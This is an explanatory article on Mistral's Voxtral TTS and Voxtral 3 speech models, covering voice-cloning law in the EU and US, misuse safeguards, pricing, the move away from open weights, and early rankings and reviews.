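A business that builds a product on Mistral's API may also have to handle marking. Mistral AI's terms describe Mistral as the provider of its own products and the customer as responsible for anything built with them. A contract can't change who counts as a provider under the law, but a company selling a phone agent with a Voxtral voice shouldn't assume that Mistral has met every legal requirement.

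Private users have fewer duties, since the Act doesn't treat someone acting in a purely personal, non-professional capacity as a deployer. William Fry reads this exception narrowly, saying it wouldn't cover someone who shares a deepfake of a local politician on social media to criticise the politician's decisions, because the clip could influence public debate.

### American law

In February 2024, weeks after the fake Biden calls in New Hampshire, the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates phone networks, ruled that AI-generated voices count as "artificial" under the Telephone Consumer Protection Act of 1991. Callers generally need a person's consent before calling them with such a voice. The FCC later fined the political consultant behind the New Hampshire calls $6 million for disguising the caller's number, not for using a cloned voice.

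The ruling covers preset voices as well as clones. A company would usually need its customers' permission to phone them using Voxtral TTS, but not to answer incoming calls with it. The ruling doesn't give people rights over their own voices or apply to fake recordings posted online.

Those rights come mainly from state law. Tennessee's ELVIS Act, in force since July 2024, protects a person's voice against unauthorised imitation. It also lets people sue anyone who distributes a tool whose primary purpose is to produce a person's voice without permission. That provision would be hard to apply to Mistral's service, which has many lawful uses, and harder still to apply to the downloadable model, which can't clone voices. California and New York also have laws on the commercial use of a person's identity.

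The NO FAKES Act, a bill that members of Congress reintroduced in April 2025, would give everyone a national right to control digital copies of their voice and appearance. If it doesn't pass before a new Congress meets in January 2027, it will lapse and its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

### Two misuses, one on each version

Suppose one person uploads a recording of a colleague's conference talk to Mistral's service and makes a fake voice message from the boss. Suppose another runs the downloaded model at home and uses a preset voice to pose as a bank's security department.

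| Safeguard | Fake boss, made on Mistral's service | Fake bank employee, made with the download |
|---|---|---|
| Consent rule | Applies, but Mistral doesn't seem to ask for proof | Beside the point, since the caller copies nobody's voice |
| Account records | Could identify the customer, unless the details are false | None |
| Watermark | Expected under the EU code but unconfirmed | Probably none |
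| Detection software | Unreliable with unfamiliar models | Unreliable with unfamiliar models |
| EU duty to disclose | The fraudster will ignore it | The fraudster will ignore it |
| FCC ruling | Applies if the message goes out by phone in the US | Applies to calls in the US |
| State laws on voices | The colleague may be able to sue, once someone identifies the culprit | Probably no one to sue over the voice |

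People who use cloned voices for fraud are already breaking the law, so requiring them to disclose that the voice is synthetic is unlikely to stop them. Disclosure rules are more useful against advertisers, political campaigns and other organisations that regulators can identify and find.

### The case for and against releasing the model this way

The strongest point in favour of Mistral's approach is that leaving the encoder out of the download stops people from using it to clone voices, even if they would ignore a licence or usage policy.

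The download may even help with detecting cloned voices. Researchers can use the preset voices to generate unlimited Voxtral speech for training detectors. Mistral's cloned voices presumably go through the same decoder, so a detector that has learned the decoder's typical flaws might recognise them too. Nobody seems to have tested this, but a large-scale test would be difficult with only a paid service.

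Critics can reply that Mistral has left the hosted service, where the cloning takes place, with weaker checks than OpenAI's. Having the speaker read out a sentence would take honest customers less than a minute. It wouldn't stop a determined criminal, but it might still prevent some misuse, and Mistral could make exceptions for people who can no longer speak. Mistral's silence about watermarking is also hard to justify, because a bank that receives a suspicious recording needs to know whether a detector exists and where to find it.

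The lack of a watermark in the downloadable version of Voxtral TTS is a smaller problem, because preset voices are of limited use for impersonation. But it is harder to fix. Mistral can add a watermark to its own service at any time, but it can't add one to copies people have already downloaded.

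## Voxtral 3 in October 2026: a successor without a public download

Nobody can download the model that replaced Voxtral TTS. On 20 October 2026 Mistral released Voxtral 3, a family of speech models that customers reach through its API or, by agreement, run on their own servers. Mistral's *Voxtral 3*, the announcement, calls the text-to-speech model Voxtral Mini TTS 3. The other models transcribe speech. (Fernandez (2026), in *Voxtral 3*, counts two text-to-speech models, but Mistral AI's documentation treats them as one model that works offline or in real time.)

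### What changed in the speech model

| | Voxtral TTS, March 2026 | Voxtral Mini TTS 3, October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Languages | 9 | More than 35, with more than 50 dialects |
| API price per 1,000 characters | $0.016 | $0.013 |
| Steering | Reference audio and the text itself | Also 34 emotion tags and 2 pace tags |
| Cloning | From about 3 seconds, on Mistral's service | From a short recording, or Pro Voice from about 30 minutes |
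| Public download | 20 preset voices, non-commercial use only | None |

The price fell 19%, to just under one cent for a minute of speech, assuming 740 characters per minute. That is a third of what ElevenLabs charged for Flash v2.5 in November, but more than Speechify's $10 per million characters for Simba 3.2.

The tags fix a weakness of Voxtral TTS, which needed an angry recording to produce an angry reading. The new model accepts emotion and pace tags with both cloned and preset voices, so one calm recording may now be enough. One recording probably won't work equally well for every emotion, since the model has to infer how that person sounds when furious.

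The delivery can also depend on the conversation so far. According to *Audio Speech*, Mistral's technical reference for speech generation, a developer can send the new text along with the earlier turns of a call, including recordings of the caller. The speech model can therefore respond to the caller's tone, which was lost in Mistral's March set-up, and might read "I can cancel that hold for you" more gently to someone who is upset. A language model still generates the words from the transcript.

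This feature works only with Mistral's own preset voices labelled "pvc", a restriction missing from the announcement's highlights. Developers can't combine it with one-off reference audio, so a company that wants its own cloned voice has to rely on tags and text.

The same reference lists pronunciation hints, with which a customer can spell out the sounds of a surname or a drug, and a setting called "expressiveness". The second is the strength of classifier-free guidance, the *α* that Mistral set to 1.2 in Voxtral TTS. Its minimum is 1.0, which turns guidance off:

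*v* = 1 · *v*(with *h*) + 0 · *v*(without *h*) = *v*(with *h*)

The name "expressiveness" may mislead people. In Voxtral TTS, a high *α* made the speech less responsive to emotion in the text. If the new model behaves the same way, turning up "expressiveness" with a calm recording could make the speech flatter.

### A voice agent for four cents a minute

Mistral also released a kit for building voice agents, based on LiveKit, another company's software for live audio. The kit connects live transcription, a language model and speech generation, and lets the language model use other programs during the call. The parts run at the same time, and Mistral promises a reply in under a second, according to Le Recul's French review *Voxtral 3* (2026).

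Mistral's sample call shows why this is harder than chaining three models. An English-speaking caller wants to book an appointment from a French referral letter and gives the reference number as "4402... sorry, 4420 1187." Software that only waits for silence could mistake the first pause for the end of the sentence and look up the wrong letter. To avoid this, the live transcription model has a separate component that uses both the sound and the meaning of the words to predict whether the speaker has finished, as Mistral's *Voxtral Transcribe 3* explained in December. In the sample, the agent finds the letter, reads a line of it aloud in French, explains it in English and books a slot once the caller agrees.

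*Voxtral 3* (Cornelißen, 2026) lists the agent at $0.04 per minute with Mistral Small 4 as the language model. Bought separately, a minute of live transcription costs 0.8 cents. If the agent talks for half of that minute, its speech comes to about 370 characters, which cost 0.5 cents. This leaves about 2.7 cents for the language model and the software that connects everything, so a developer with a cheap language model could perhaps pay less by assembling the parts.

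Four cents a minute is low compared with other complete agents. ElevenLabs charges eight cents and Deepgram 7.5, according to Le Recul. But Mistral's price doubles with a larger language model, and Le Recul notes that the price table includes no phone number or call charges.

### What 30 minutes of audio add

Pro Voice is Mistral's new service for customers who need more than basic voice cloning. Mistral promises to use about 30 minutes of recordings to reproduce a speaker's character, emotional range and speaking style across languages.

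Three seconds of speech is about 36 characters of text, roughly the length of "Thanks for calling, how can I help?" That sentence has no *b*, *m*, *v* or *sh*, so a model that clones a voice from it has to use similar voices in its training data to infer how the speaker pronounces those sounds. It also has to infer how the speaker laughs, hesitates or tells a joke, and a colleague may notice mistakes that a stranger would miss.

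More audio also makes it easier to distinguish a speaker's habits from chance variation. Suppose a speaker's pitch rises by four semitones on average at the end of a question, but varies by about two semitones from one question to the next. A model that estimates the average rise from one question will typically be off by two semitones. With 30 questions, the error falls to 2 / √30 ≈ 0.4 semitones.

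The recordings still have to contain what the customer wants. Half an hour of calm narration says little about how someone sounds when excited.

In Voxtral TTS, each second of reference audio takes up 12.5 positions in the backbone's input, and each position needs about 106,000 bytes of memory. Ten seconds of audio therefore takes 13 MB, but 30 minutes would take 22,500 positions and about 2.4 GB for every request. It makes more sense to train the model further on the recordings once and store the result, as ElevenLabs does for its professional clones. Pro Voice probably works similarly.

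Nobody outside Mistral seems to have tested whether Pro Voice's extra audio helps. In the Turkish experiment by Ozkose and colleagues, nine seconds of audio did about as well as 20 hours. That gives some reason for doubt, but the experiment's similarity scores mostly don't measure the qualities that Pro Voice is supposed to improve. Le Recul's price table doesn't list Pro Voice, so customers can't easily judge whether the improvement is worth paying for.

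Customers can still clone a voice from a short sample. On 5 December, Mistral's documentation described the new model as working with "preset or cloned voices". According to Mistral's references for speech generation and saved voices, customers can include a one-off recording with each request or upload a sample to create a saved voice. The saved-vo voices reference sorts voices into "ivc" and "pvc", common industry abbreviations for instant and professional voice cloning. Neither reference gives a minimum sample length, so it isn't clear whether three seconds is still enough.

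### Self-deployment without a download

Mistral's announcement offers Voxtral 3 "for self-deployment on your own infrastructure". Six days later, Bartlett (2026) reported in *Mistral's new voice model stays on Mistral's servers* that there was nothing to download from Hugging Face. Both are right, because Mistral doesn't release the weights openly. A company contacts Mistral's sales team, signs a contract and receives the model for its own servers. Le Recul checked the licences in Mistral's documentation and reached the same conclusion.

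Bartlett's headline is therefore too strong, since customers big enough to negotiate can run the model outside Mistral's servers. Bartlett also contrasts Voxtral 3 with "every Voxtral before it", but Mistral had already withheld the weights of Voxtral Mini Transcribe V2 in February. Le Recul more accurately calls this the first Voxtral generation without any open model.

Mistral gradually stopped offering its speech models for public download. It published both models in July 2025, one of two in February 2026 and an incomplete version of Voxtral TTS in March, but offered no download of Voxtral 3 in October.

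Mistral doesn't seem to have given a reason for withholding the weights. A commercial motive fits better than fraud prevention, since open weights would let other hosting companies undercut Mistral's prices. Preventing fraud could explain why it withheld the speech model, but not the other Voxtral 3 models, which only turn speech into text and so can't be used to impersonate anyone. The commercial motive is still an inference from what Mistral did. The company continues to publish the weights of other models, including Ministral 3B and Mistral Small 4, the language models on which the new transcription models are built.

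By early December the position hadn't visibly changed. On 1 December Mistral published a long technical account of the transcription models and released a tool from that work that standardizes transcripts before errors are counted, but it didn't announce any weights. Le Recul found all the new models marked "Public Preview" in October, so Mistral could still publish some of them when the preview ends, but it hasn't promised to.

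For a bank or a hospital, the new terms may be no worse than the old ones. It couldn't use the March download commercially, and a contract lets it keep recordings on its own machines. API customers have to be more careful. They can choose European, American or worldwide servers, but Le Recul points out that choosing Europe doesn't by itself determine how long Mistral keeps the conversations.

Researchers, hobbyists and small companies lose more. They can't measure the model's speed on their own hardware, compress it for a laptop or study its speech without paying for each request. Bartlett suggests two other models. The small version of Alibaba's Qwen3-TTS clones voices, speaks ten languages and takes up 2.5 GB, and its Apache licence allows commercial use. Fish Audio's Drama 3 covers 83 languages and is free for companies with less than $500,000 in annual revenue, but it needs 37 GB of graphics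 memory. Bartlett hadn't yet tested either model and took the figures from the developers' pages.

### First rankings and first complaints

At launch, Voxtral Mini TTS 3 ranked twelfth in two of Artificial Analysis' arenas. Voxtral TTS had ranked 38th in the main English arena in August, so the new model is a clear improvement if that arena is one of the two. Twelfth place still falls short of the "state-of-the-art" that Mistral's announcement claims for the family, though the rank doesn't show how far ahead the leaders are.

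Le Recul made a similar complaint about the whole release, saying that the progress is real but that several of Mistral's claims to first place look less clear in its own charts. In transcription, for example, the October announcement names three competitors that Voxtral Small Transcribe 3 beats across many languages, but the chart below it also includes a Microsoft model with the same error rate, about 4%. Mistral's December account acknowledges the tie.

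Early users were harsher. GYIBB's *Mistral Voxtral 3 Review (2026)*, a digest of about 20 comments, mostly from the programmers' forum Hacker News, gave the release 4 out of 10. Commenters objected to the closed weights, the lack of a free trial and the confusing names. Some also thought the speech sounded more artificial than "Voxtral 1" in side-by-side clips. They presumably meant Voxtral TTS, because the first Voxtral models couldn't generate speech.

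That last complaint conflicts with the arena result, which deserves more weight because arena voters don't know which model they are hearing. The commenters did know, and some were already annoyed about the missing download. GYIBB also collected the comments within two days of the release and rates its own confidence as low. But the commenters could be right about particular voices, since voices within one system differ so much. Customers who already use Voxtral TTS should compare the two models on their own texts before switching.

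GYIBB also lists "no self-hosting" among the drawbacks, but companies with a contract can self-host. Some commenters praised Voxtral 3 as a good option for European companies that need to control their data.

### What became of Voxtral TTS

Mistral deprecated Voxtral TTS on 31 October, eleven days after releasing its successor and seven months after the original launch. Deprecation usually means that existing programs keep working for a time but developers shouldn't build new ones with the model. Mistral's documentation page, *Voxtral TTS*, fits this usage, since it recommends Voxtral Mini TTS 3 "for new integrations" and shows no shutdown date. Customers could probably still generate speech with the old model in early December.

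The same page still listed the weights under CC BY-NC 4.0 on 3 December, so the March download is apparently still available. Even if Mistral removed it, people who have a copy could keep using and sharing it for non-commercial purposes, because a Creative Commons licence can't be revoked.

The cloning feature has no such protection, because it depends on the unpublished encoder. Once Mistral switches off the hosted version, the public will have only the 20 preset voices, and outside researchers will no longer be able to repeat the cloning tests behind Mistral's comparison with ElevenLabs.
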